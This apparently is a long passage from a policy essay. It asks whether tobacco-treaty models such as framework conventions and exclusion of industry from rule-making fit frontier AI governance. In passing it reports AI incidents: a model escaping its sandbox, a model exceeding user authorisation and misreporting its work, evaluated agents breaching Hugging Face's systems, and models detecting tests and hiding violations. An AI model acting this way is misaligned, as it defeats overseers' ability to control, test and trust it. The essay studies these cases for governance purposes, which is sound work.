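Villalobos and Maas argue for a framework convention partly because they fear that AI law will split into two camps. The United States and its allies might agree on safety obligations for AI models light enough to protect their lead. China might organise a second group, mostly of poorer countries, to share the benefits of AI and strictly limit its risks. A framework convention could include both groups, because its first obligations would be vague enough for either to accept. Every member would also have a right to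 take part in later negotiations, and one set of institutions would cover many issues.

They also argue that states don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. This is one half of the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, regulators cannot foresee its effects, and by the time they can, the technology may be too well established to change. A two-stage treaty lets states postpone the details until they know more. A detailed treaty could instead hold them to rules based on today's understanding for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

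Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that starting with a framework has drawbacks. Some governments will treat the minimum duties as all they have to do. The harms of AI may come sooner than those of climate change or be harder to repair. And if states settle for a framework because they are deadlocked, they will probably find the protocols hard to negotiate too.

Their answer is a hybrid convention with firm duties wherever states already agree. It could also list the protocols that states must negotiate, set a deadline for each, and make access to other members' markets depend on compliance. An international body would start checking compliance immediately.

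It is less clear how much states agree on. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but states that support those broad goals may not agree on a ban. Agreement can also disappear during negotiations. In 2024, Villalobos and Maas suggested that a convention might prohibit highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the same ban could cover products already in use.

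Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, set out a more detailed plan for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Their convention would have three aims and nine possible protocols:

- To share the benefits of AI, protocols on access, global public goods and benefit sharing.
- To manage its risks, protocols on public safety, concentration, manipulation and military uses.
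- To make decisions that people everywhere can accept, protocols on legitimate and effective decisions and on global dialogue about future AI.

The public safety protocol would come first and sort AI systems into four tiers. Low-risk systems would need no international regulation. Developers of higher-risk systems would need a licence based on common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk systems, and nobody could build extreme-risk systems until adequate safety measures existed. The protocol would also create a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to monitor compliance, and a way to settle disputes.

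Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to adopt the convention and its first protocol or protocols as soon as possible, with a core group of countries going first if necessary. The tobacco negotiators also hoped to produce protocols alongside their convention, but they produced none, and more than twenty years later the convention has only one.

### How long protocols take

The table shows how long five protocols took to come into force. Villalobos and Maas give the intervals for the environmental treaties.

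| Protocol | Parent convention adopted | Parent in force | Protocol in force | Time between entries into force | Time since parent's adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal (ozone) | 1985 | 1988 | 1989 | 4 months | 4 years |
| Cartagena (modified organisms) | 1992 | 1993 | 2003 | 10 years | 11 years |
| Kyoto (greenhouse gases) | 1992 | 1994 | 2005 | 11 years | 13 years |
| Illicit trade in tobacco | 2003 | 2005 | 2018 | 13 years | 15 years |
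| Nagoya (genetic resources) | 1992 | 1993 | 2014 | 21 years | 22 years |

The four-month figure makes the Montreal Protocol look faster than it was. States adopted it in 1987, before its parent convention was in force, so the ratification periods of the two treaties overlapped. Four years is a fairer figure, and it is still by far the shortest. The 21-year figure makes the Nagoya Protocol look slower than it was, because states took up its subject late rather than negotiating for all 21 years.

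Ratification accounts for much of the delay. States adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but it took more than seven years to come into force. Parties to the tobacco convention adopted their protocol in 2012, seven years after the convention took effect, and it came into force in 2018. Better negotiators could not have shortened ratification much, because the texts were already finished.

Frontier AI changes much faster than this. In September 2024, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* named GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude 4 among the coming models that governments would test. By December 2026, the leading models were GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Belfield also estimated that OpenAI had used 10,000 times more computing power to train GPT-4 than GPT-2, and that the largest training runs could grow by another factor of 10,000 by 2030.

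If a framework convention on AI had come into force in 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2, a protocol on Kyoto's timetable would take effect in 2030. Belfield projects that developers could by then be using 100 million times as much computing power as GPT-2 needed. Even a protocol that took four years, as the Montreal Protocol did, would not have taken effect until 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4.

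Protocols could still be useful for subjects that change slowly, such as compensation for harm or the sharing of benefits, but they are poorly suited to defining which models are dangerous.

### Guidelines as a faster route

The tobacco parties avoided some of this delay by adopting guidelines at their COPs, since guidelines do not need ratification. They adopted the Article 5.3 Guidelines in 2008, three years after the convention came into force and ten years before the protocol did.

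The recommendations lacked legal force, and by 2015 the average party had acted on only about four of the 24 that Fooks and colleagues checked.

A binding text does not guarantee action either, as the illicit-trade protocol shows. *EU Is Failing To Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade And Rising Health Risks* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the EU's auditors found nearly one in ten cigarettes on the EU market in 2023 was smuggled or illegally made. Finance and health ministries share responsibility for the protocol, and customs agencies are shut out of important policy discussions. Belgian and Polish customs officers can search suspected factories without a warrant, but Romanian officers can only make administrative enquiries. Legal force probably matters most with a government that does not want to comply, because a guideline gives it an easy excuse not to.

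Guidelines are also fast only when the parties agree. In November 2025 the tobacco COP could not reach consensus on e-cigarettes and postponed the question until 2027. AI developers could replace a generation of models during a delay that long.

The rules for frontier AI would have to change often. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most proposals regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations chips perform. The thresholds proposed for international agreements run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. By Belfield's figures, the lowest would have covered GPT-2, and the highest would have covered GPT-4 but not GPT-2.

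Any such threshold goes out of date, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. One proposal would have the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Heim and Koessler, as reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. A COP that meets every two years would be too slow for either schedule.

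Safety tests are even less settled. Changing how testers word their questions can alter a model's results considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Researchers also disagree about whether governments should have to show that a model is dangerous before stopping it, or the developer should have to show that it is safe. A treaty could settle who has the burden of proof for a long time, because that is a political choice. But a protocol that fixed the wording of a test would oblige governments to keep using it after evaluators had found a better one.

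A more promising design would put the duty in the convention and leave the numbers and methods to a standing technical body. The convention might prohibit training a model above the current threshold without independent testing, and the body would publish the threshold. Some national and regional laws already work this way. The EU's AI Act, for example, leaves revisions of its threshold to the AI Office.

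Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every party without another ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify. An AI convention built the same way could lower a computing threshold within months, but might need years to replace computing power with a different measure of risk.

Governments would be agreeing to numbers they had not seen. Some would insist on a veto, which would bring back the delay, or on a right to opt out, which would weaken the rule. Premise 2 is therefore plausible if the convention itself contains the main duties and a quick way to update them, but hard to believe if it leaves those duties to protocols.

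### The Council of Europe's convention

States have already negotiated one framework convention on AI, through the Council of Europe, and its vague first text has not led to specific rules for frontier models. The text contains no threshold or test for such models. The Council of Europe's summary lists principles that AI activities must respect, such as privacy, equality and accountability. Parties must assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People must be told when they are dealing with a machine, and anyone significantly affected by an AI system must be able to challenge its decisions. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, points out that the convention creates no new rights and applies existing ones to AI.

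The hardest argument was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. In January 2024 the United States and allies including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if it did, according to the law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). They wanted companies covered only if a government opted in, while the EU wanted them covered unless a government opted out. Hundreds of AI experts signed an open letter urging negotiators not "to abdicate our rights", as CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reports.

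The American side mostly won. The convention automatically covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's duties or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the duties to private companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. Companies can therefore have quite different obligations in different countries under the same treaty.

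The companies got this result with little effort. Meta, Microsoft and IBM attended the wider meetings, but only governments sat in the drafting group. Hoxtell found that company representatives said little because they realised early that the treaty would not trouble them. Hoxtell also found that their attendance dropped after the July 2023 draft.

Governments kept companies out of the drafting room and still wrote a text that suited the companies, which is a problem for supporters of an exclusion rule. The US government had its own reasons for favoring such a text, since Congress had not given it broad power to regulate private AI companies, and an exclusion rule would not have changed those reasons.

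The two sides swapped positions on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover security uses, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on those uses. The European Commission could not agree, because EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and had given the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it.

The final text lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. It does not apply to national defence. It also excludes research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore spend months training a dangerous model before the convention clearly applied to it.

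The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member, ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). As of October 2026, 20 states had signed but none had ratified. The tobacco convention needed 40 ratifications and came into force within two years of its adoption, whereas the AI convention had one ratification after 29 months.

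Hoxtell expects the treaty to reach five ratifications eventually but thinks the United States is very unlikely to ratify it under President Trump. If that is right, negotiators weakened the treaty to attract a country that will not join, at least for now.

### Treaties with verification from the start

Some researchers would rather begin with a specific treaty that lets outsiders check compliance. Scholefield and colleagues propose one that would require audits of any model above a set computing threshold, and of its developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable.

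Belfield proposes an international agency that would monitor national regulators, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would stop countries from importing advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. Losing access to chips would be a real penalty, which the tobacco convention lacks.

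Officials could register each advanced chip and run random audits to check whether it was where its owner said. They could also send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Auditors would learn only whether the chip was in use, so the company could keep its work confidential. Belfield thinks monitoring is feasible because so few firms are involved. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under international export controls each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

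A specific treaty needs one round of ratification, while a framework with protocols needs at least two. But states must agree on the threshold, the inspections and the power to pause development before the treaty binds anyone, which could take longer than agreeing on a vague convention. Belfield, who favours these institutions, says they may take years or decades to build. The plan also assumes that the best models will keep needing huge concentrations of chips. If developers find much more efficient algorithms, or learn to spread training across many sites, counting chips will reveal less.

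The two approaches overlap. Cass-Beggs and colleagues' safety protocol would create much of the same machinery as a specific treaty, and a hybrid convention could include verification in its first text. Belfield's early steps, such as requiring companies to report large training runs and letting safety institutes test models, can start under national law while diplomats negotiate. That is a considerable advantage over a plan that leaves the specific rules to a later protocol.

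### Where states could negotiate now

The UN has the widest membership. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that the UN's Global Dialogue should produce a framework for evaluating frontier AI. The guidance says this would take several years, and the Dialogue cannot make binding rules. The General Assembly could open treaty negotiations, but its members are divided over the UN's role in AI.

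States could also negotiate under the Council of Europe's convention. Once it is in force, its COP could adopt a protocol on frontier models. Any state can join, but China, India and Russia did not help write the convention and may not want to build on it.

The United Kingdom has proposed a third option. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so the talks would involve the governments that host most leading developers.

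G20 agreements are normally political commitments without legal force, so leaders could finish the compact within a year but would not be obliged to carry it out. The compact would help a treaty mainly by showing where governments really agree. If leaders promise to disclose serious incidents, for example, that promise is specific enough for negotiators to turn into a legal duty.

If governments agreed the compact in 2027 and opened treaty talks in January 2028, they might move at roughly the speed of the tobacco negotiations. Those took two years and seven months to produce a text, which came into force 21 months later. On that timetable an AI convention would bind its first parties in about May 2032, and any protocol that waited for the convention would come later.

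## Whether AI companies' interests are opposed to public safety as tobacco companies' are

Even if states could write binding AI rules quickly, their reason for keeping AI companies out of the drafting would depend on premise 3, that the companies' interests are opposed to public safety strongly enough to justify special treatment. The parties to the tobacco convention based their rule on an "irreconcilable" conflict between the industry and public health. That description relies on several facts about cigarettes and the companies that sell them, only some of which are also true of frontier AI.

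### Four parts of the tobacco claim

Cigarettes kill people who use them exactly as the manufacturer intends. Most uses of frontier AI, such as writing code or summarising a contract, do not kill the user. The serious harms that people fear would come from misuse, or from models doing things their developers never intended. AI is worse in one respect, because a frontier model can cause trouble before it goes on sale, whereas a cigarette harms nobody until it is lit. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed-off system in which developers run a model).

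Tobacco companies earn more when people smoke more, so their profits rise with the harm. AI developers earn nothing from a disaster, but they earn more by releasing capable models sooner, which can make a disaster more likely. Unlike a cigarette company, a developer could often reduce the risk and still make most of its profit.

Health officials would prefer that nobody smoked, whereas governments want people to use AI, for example to develop medicines. Even Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), who compare technology companies with tobacco companies in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, acknowledge that most people think technology companies have benefited society overall. But governments may not want some kinds of AI at all, at least for now, such as systems that develop their own successors without human direction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open.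 We need to act* (2026) that AI systems should not do this until it is safe.

Finally, tobacco companies have a proven record of deceit. In 1954 they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to put people's health above every other consideration, though they privately accepted the studies linking smoking to lung cancer. They also paid for research through a council, but the people who controlled its money, usually lawyers, refused to fund proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive or smoking was dangerous.

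Nobody appears to have produced comparable evidence about AI companies. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", but they do not claim that technology companies distort research on purpose, because they cannot prove it. They point out that only litigation revealed the tobacco companies' intentions. In 1990, much less evidence was also available against the tobacco companies, because the first research based on their internal files did not appear until 1995.

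A leak or a lawsuit could therefore change the answer on whether AI companies have deceived the public, but it would not make AI like tobacco in other respects. The Article 5.3 Guidelines base the irreconcilable conflict between the tobacco industry and public health on the product rather than the industry's conduct.

*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* argues that testing an industry this way is a mistake. It attributes the conflict to a company's aim of maximising profit, and therefore finds the same conflict in food, alcohol, gambling and pharmaceuticals. In its view, the product determines only how much harm follows if governments ignore the conflict. It argues that any industry whose sales a policy could affect should stay out of developing that policy, though governments may need to consult the industry about carrying it out.

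This position is consistent, but it makes the comparison with tobacco unnecessary. The same reasoning would require governments to keep airlines out of aviation safety policy, and it would let them exclude AI companies without learning anything about AI. It also leaves out how much conflicts of interest vary in severity. An airline loses passengers when its planes crash, so profit gives it some reason to want safe planes. AI developers have a similar reason to want safe AI, and premise 3 depends on how strong that reason is.

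### When a risk is worth taking for the company

Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend three more months testing it. Waiting would cost the company $1 billion in lost business. The tests would prevent an accident that otherwise has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the company $50 billion and everyone else $450 billion. On average, skipping the tests costs the company $0.5 billion, which is less than the cost of waiting, so it releases the model. The average cost to everyone, including the company, is $5 billion, so the public would be better off if the company waited.

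This company does not want to hurt anyone, and it would lose a great deal in an accident. It makes the wrong choice because outsiders would bear most of the harm. A law that made it pay for all the damage would change its decision, but only if it could afford to pay. Liability therefore works worst for the largest disasters. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the value of OpenAI and of Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so neither could cover an accident costing $5 trillion.

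Competition discourages AI companies from delaying a release, because customers may move to a rival that releases first. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). His statement suggests that competition sometimes gets in the way. In November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared safety standards but also praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Competition can have both of these benefits and still discourage companies from waiting.

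The developer in the example would also estimate the 1% chance of an accident, and it would have a large financial interest in a lower figure. Lehane acknowledges that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing such risks. Tobacco companies had a similar arrangement in the United Kingdom, where governments relied for decades on voluntary agreements that the companies regularly broke. The first agreement, in 1972, provided for packets to carry "health hints" such as advice to leave a long stub.

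### Research money and calls for more evidence

A government that distrusts the companies' estimates might turn to universities, but the companies fund much of the research there. Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table gives the results for professors who had disclosed enough about their funding.

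| Professors | Had received a company's grant or award | Had any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% (77 of 149) | 84% (125 of 148) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 58% (19 of 33) | 97% (32 of 33) |

The 97% figure is less alarming than it looks. It counts an internship from ten years ago the same as a current grant, and it leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose funding was unknown. Ethics researchers had only slightly more ties than their colleagues, so the companies may have been funding computer science in general. The study also covers only elite universities and ethics papers up to April 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is better evidence about the field's past than about its present.

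Money can influence research even if nobody intends it to. A professor who needs a grant may choose questions that a company is likely to pay for. The tobacco industry's council supported much sound science, but most of its money went to work unrelated to the effects of smoking. If AI companies mostly fund technical fixes for biased models, researchers may publish many good papers on bias but few on whether a company should have released the model at all.

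Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that AI companies also influence the evidence by choosing what to disclose. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them, though one would have helped other researchers.

Casper and colleagues also describe a "deny and delay" strategy that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. An industry promotes biased science that casts doubt on a risk, then says governments need more evidence before acting. To show how similar the arguments sound, they quote a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco alongside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised a Californian AI bill.

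AI companies call for more evidence in words similar to those tobacco companies used, but this does not prove that their motives are similar. By 1965, doctors had good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. The evidence on catastrophic risks from AI was much less settled in 2024, and people with no money at stake also asked for more of it. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as a single group.

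Casper and colleagues' more specific complaint, about undisclosed conflicts of interest, is harder to dismiss. In 2024, 17 researchers published an article arguing that far-reaching AI policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had business ties that the article did not disclose. The article later carried a note that some affiliations were missing, without listing them. These ties are conflicts of interest in the strict sense, and a disclosure rule would have dealt with them. For the wider problem, Casper and colleagues recommend rules that make companies produce evidence, which would leave less excuse for delaying regulation.

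### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

AI companies are also spending more to influence governments directly. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

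Much larger sums went into the midterm elections in November. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million from AI companies and a few rich individuals. The money went to groups that do not disclose their donors and to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they act independently of candidates. Two rival networks accounted for most of the super PAC spending. The table combines figures from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

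| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Notable backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary in New York | More than $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

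Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections.

Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November, most of the Republicans that either network supported in close races also lost.

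The companies may have considerable influence even when the candidates they back lose. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. That money could hardly have changed who won, but it may have earned some goodwill from candidates who were going to win anyway.

The networks' disagreement is a more important difference from tobacco, because cigarette companies did not pay for a rival campaign in favour of the tobacco convention. Public First's spending contradicts an AI safety campaigner's claim to Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Anthropic can accept stronger safeguards and stay in business, so its money does not represent people who want frontier development to stop.

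### Companies that ask for regulation

OpenAI now asks for regulation too. In September 2026 Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules, independent assessments and reports of serious incidents. Lehane also listed three state laws that OpenAI had supported, including the RAISE Act, and endorsed four California bills. The company had declined to endorse some of those bills before, and Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in what AI could do.

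This is better than opposition, but OpenAI's record is mixed. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois, according to Fortune (2026). Brockman was among the biggest donors to the network that spent millions against a co-author of the RAISE Act. The donations were personal, and OpenAI may not have agreed with how the network used them. But a politician trying to learn what OpenAI's leaders thought of such laws would have found contradictory evidence.

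Philip Morris publicly expressed sympathy for the tobacco convention while working against it. A company can support regulation in general without giving up much. Its support is more likely to be sincere if it backs a specific clause that would delay its own products, especially if its lobbyists also back that clause in private.

Tobacco companies have more recently presented their new products as part of the solution, and they use these products to argue that they deserve a role in policymaking. Philip Morris International promotes heated tobacco and nicotine pouches as the way to a "smoke-free future". *Technovation and Narrative Power* (Lehmann, Schürch and Ruggia, 2026) describes how the company held "Technovation" events in Washington and Stockholm in 2026 to present itself as a technology company.

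AI companies make a similar argument. Lehane wants to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer, and says that frontier models can help defenders protect important systems before attackers have equally powerful tools. In both industries, companies offer their newest products as a remedy for a danger their products helped create, and governments rely partly on those companies to know whether the remedy works.

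AI companies differ from tobacco companies in what would happen if one of them stopped. Philip Morris International could reduce smoking by selling fewer cigarettes, and a smoker can quit without its new products. If one AI developer stopped, its rivals would continue, and people would still need defences against their models. AI tools may be among the best defences. That is a good reason for governments to buy or test them, but it does not show that the seller should help decide how strict the safety rules are.

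### Three hard cases

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it after the model failed the company's own safety tests. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting what it had done. A cigarette company that cancelled every product that failed a safety test would have nothing to sell, because no cigarette would pass. OpenAI's decision is good evidence against calling the conflict between AI companies' interests and public safety irreconcilable.

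The cancellation is weaker evidence that OpenAI would be as careful with every risk. Businesses do not want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. It would have less commercial reason to hold back a model that served its customers well but made it easier for a few of them to attack others. OpenAI also chose the tests and the pass mark, and it confirmed the cancellation only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Outsiders cannot tell how many earlier models only just passed.

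Anthropic's draft bill is a harder case because the company had already paid to promote stronger safeguards. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's version, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

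Anthropic may have believed that a stricter bill could not pass, preferred terms that were easier for itself, or both. The draft fits either explanation. A month before the leak, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argued that large companies do not need to capture rules they created.

A company can sincerely want a law and still have an interest in weakening its details. For example, if the government has to prove imminent catastrophe before it can act, a developer can keep selling a model that is probably dangerous but has not yet caused harm. A legislature following the tobacco Guidelines would have refused a company's draft whatever its merits. Under a disclosure rule, Congress could have used the draft, but the public would have known from the start who wrote it.

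Finally, a developer may support rules that hurt its rivals. Export controls were among the main subjects of Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). If an American developer asked for tighter controls on advanced chips and got them, it would gain because Chinese developers would find it harder to train competing models. The controls could still be good policy, and Belfield proposes restricting chips for safety reasons. The company's interest is a reason to check its argument with people who would gain nothing from the controls.

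Safety rules can also hurt smaller rivals. An audit costing $10 million a year would barely affect a company worth nearly $1 trillion, but it could keep a start-up out of the market. Lehane's proposal largely avoids this problem by covering only a few well-resourced laboratories. It would mainly burden OpenAI and its largest competitors, so it is hard to explain as just an attempt to keep newcomers out.

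### Which description fits

If the conflict between AI companies' interests and public safety were irreconcilable, governments could justify a general exclusion rule like the one for tobacco, refusing the companies' drafts, partnerships and donations on every AI question. If the conflict were partial, with the companies always wanting somewhat less safety than the public, disclosure and recusal of officials with ties to the companies might be enough. If it varied by issue, governments could exclude the companies from some decisions and hear them on others.

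The evidence fits the last description best. OpenAI had its own reasons to shelve a deceptive model. Anthropic supported regulation in general but stood to gain from a weak power to block models. The table applies this description to six kinds of decision.

| Decision | Developers' likely interest | Rule it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| How safe a model must be before training or release | Opposed, because delay costs them and outsiders bear much of the risk | Exclusion |
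| Who tests models and who has the burden of proof | Opposed | Exclusion |
| Penalties and liability | Opposed | Exclusion |
| Protecting models from theft | Mostly shared, because theft also costs the developer | Disclosure |
| Reporting of incidents | Mixed: they can learn from others' failures but want to hide their own | Disclosure, with officials deciding what companies must report |
| Export controls and rules for smaller developers | Differs between companies | Disclosure, with evidence from rivals and independent experts |

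Not everyone should accept this classification, because it assumes that developers can make frontier AI reasonably safe and still sell it. Someone who thinks that any much more capable system would probably escape human control will see the companies' main business as the danger. On that view, no further frontier development is acceptable, and it is fair to call the conflict "irreconcilable" even if every executive is honest. People who disagree about premise 3 may therefore agree about how the companies behave but not about how dangerous the technology is.

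Premise 3 is too broad if it covers everything AI companies want, but it is plausible for the first three decisions in the table, which would probably be central to a frontier AI treaty. Excluding companies from only those decisions has a practical weakness, though. Tobacco companies claimed to share the government's aims on smuggling, and used this to get meetings with officials who also influenced taxes. An AI company could use talks about cybersecurity in the same way, so the officials who work with developers on security should not also decide when a model is safe enough to release.

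## Whether AI rules can be written without the companies

Excluding developers from decisions about safety makes sense only if governments can make those decisions well on their own. Premise 4 is that they can. The success of some tobacco laws is weak evidence for this premise, because health ministries needed little information that only cigarette companies had.

### What tobacco regulators needed to know

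Officials can write tobacco taxes, advertising bans and smoking bans without learning how to make a cigarette, and the rules still work when a company changes its blend. A finance ministry that raises the tobacco tax can track legal cigarette sales through its own receipts and smoking rates through surveys. Anyone can recognise a cigarette advertisement on a billboard, and an inspector can enforce a smoking ban in a bar largely by smell.

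Rules that depended on technical knowledge of the product worked less well. From the late 1960s, the US government had cigarettes tested for tar and nicotine on machines that took puffs of a fixed size. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filters, which let in air and lowered the readings. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips and inhaled more deeply, so "light" brands had little or no health benefit.

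A test of an AI model can fail in a similar way to a machine test of cigarettes. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them and at producing misleading results.

### What AI regulators need from developers

Most safety rules for frontier AI depend on facts about the product, and developers hold most of those facts.

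| What a regulator needs | What it is for | Who else may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Testing a model before anyone can misuse it | Usually nobody |
| Training details | Applying a computing threshold; explaining a model's behaviour | Chip and cloud suppliers, in part |
| Incident reports | Learning from failures, including those inside the company | Victims, if they notice |
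| Test results, including failures | Checking whether the developer ignored a warning | Evaluators the developer has let in |
| Skilled staff | Understanding everything above | Universities, safety institutes and rival companies |

Two cases from 2026 show how much outsiders depend on this access. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own tests. To check that account, an outside evaluator would have needed the test records and the unreleased model.

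The other case was a break-in during the summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced an assessment of the incident. The panel's gravest concern was that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they have done. Hugging Face could look for traces of the intrusion on its own servers. But to tell whether an agent knowingly broke an instruction, investigators would need to see the instruction and a record of what the agent did, which the developer would normally have.

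Many governments could not use this material even if they had it. According to the panel's July report, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, so people who have worked with the largest systems are also concentrated in those two countries. Even if a treaty gave every party the right to inspect a model, most could lack anyone qualified to do it.

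### Supplying information, giving advice and making decisions

Regulators can depend on developers without letting them help write the rules. Drug companies run most trials of their own medicines and give regulators the data, but they do not vote on whether to approve the medicines.

Suppose a regulator has to decide how good a model may be at hacking before its developer must keep it off the market. The developer could contribute to that decision in three ways, and an exclusion rule can treat each differently.

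The law could require a company to give officials access to its model and hand over its test results. This would give the company no say in where the limit goes, and officials could punish a false answer. Even the tobacco Guidelines allow contact that is "strictly necessary" for regulation. But a company that runs fewer tests has less to report, so the law would also have to require particular tests.

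The developer could also give technical advice. One of its engineers might point out that the regulator's test underestimates the model because the testers gave it too little time or too few tools, which officials might never have discovered on their own. But the engineer might also say that a much cheaper test is just as good, and officials might not know whether to believe it. If the advice is written and public, rivals and academics can challenge it. Advice about hacking can't always be published, because the details could help attackers, so the regulator would need independent experts who could see confidential material.

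Finally, the company could take part in deciding how much risk the public should accept. This is a political question on which its engineers have no special knowledge, and the company has a great deal of money at stake. The regulator loses almost nothing by keeping the company out of this decision.

A company that only advises a regulator can easily end up making the decision. Whoever designs a test largely determines which models pass. If the regulator employs nobody who could design one, it will probably adopt the company's proposal, and the company will have made the rule without voting on it. American aviation shows the risk of relying on companies. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees approve parts of the 737 MAX's design on its behalf, and Boeing played down the importance of a flight-control system that later contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.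 Premise 4 therefore depends at least as much on whom the regulator employs as on whom it excludes from decisions.

### How other technical bodies handle interested experts

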